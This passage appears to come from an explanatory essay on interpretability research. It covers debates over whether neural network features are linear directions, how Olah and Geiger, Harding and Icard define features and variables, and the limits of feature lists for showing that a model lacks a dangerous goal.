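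Some features have more complicated shapes than a single direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol as a direction and its place in a sequence as the vector's length along that direction. They also cite language model features that need several dimensions. As of 2025, they knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite some of the same work as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. The two groups disagree partly about what counts as linear, since a feature can trace a curve within a flat subspace.

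Olah, who defends the idea of features, admits that the term is hard to define. He suggests that features are whatever independent units a network's representations divide into, whether or not people can understand them. This definition allows for something like a loop counter and excludes arbitrary mixtures such as "car and cat", but it assumes that independent units exist.

Geiger, Harding and Icard allow a variable to correspond to an operation on the network that has the right effects, even if no fixed set of activations stores the variable's value. Their account can therefore include some tacit knowledge, but it also permits more of the contrived alignments that flexible maps produce.

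The objections also matter less for some purposes than for others. To show that a model represents a carried one, a researcher only needs to find that feature and test its effects, whatever the rest of the network is like. But checking a list of the model's features can show that it has no representation of some dangerous goal only if the list is complete and the model would store such a goal as a feature.
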